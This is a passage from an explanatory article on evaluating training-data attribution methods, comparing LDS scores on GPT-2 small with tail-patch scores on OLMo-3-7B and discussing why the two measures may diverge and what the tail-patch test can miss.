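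The paper then used only the tail-patch test on OLMo-3-7B (7 billion parameters) and Apertus-70B (70 billion). The table compares the best LDS results on GPT-2 small with the best tail-patch results on OLMo-3-7B.

| Method | LDS, GPT-2 small | Rise in probability, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.010 | 0.14% |
| Gradient products | 0.058 | 0.41% |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 0.55% |
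| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.99% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the distances are not. Gradient products, which ignore the curvature of the loss, had less than a fifth of LoGRA's LDS but three-quarters of its tail-patch score. The models and datasets differ, so this comparison does not show that the two measures disagree. But the tail-patch test may well favour gradient products. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent on k examples with learning rate η,

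fall in the loss on q ≈ (η/k) × (sum of ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(i) over the k examples)

The k examples with the largest gradient products are the best possible choice for such a step, even if those products predict the effect of retraining poorly. LoGRA and LoRIF still scored higher than gradient products on OLMo-3-7B. The paper compressed the gradients before multiplying them, which makes the products less accurate, and real training steps don't follow the formula exactly.

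The test can also miss examples that retraining would identify. By the end of training, the gradient on a fully memorized document is almost zero, so another training step on it changes the model very little. Retraining without the document could still greatly reduce the probability of a query that depends on it. A high tail-patch score shows that more training on the selected examples helps with the query, but not that the model learned its answer from them.

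Another limitation is that the check used GPT-2 small. OLMo-3-7B is 56 times larger, and Apertus-70B is about 560 times larger. The learning rate and the number of examples were also chosen by hand for each large model, so tail-patch scores are not comparable between models. By the earlier estimate, an LDS evaluation of a one-billion-parameter model would take about 130,000 processor-hours. A large laboratory could run that evaluation to test whether the two measures still agree at eight times the size of GPT-2 small, but the same test at seven billion parameters would take 50 times as much computation.
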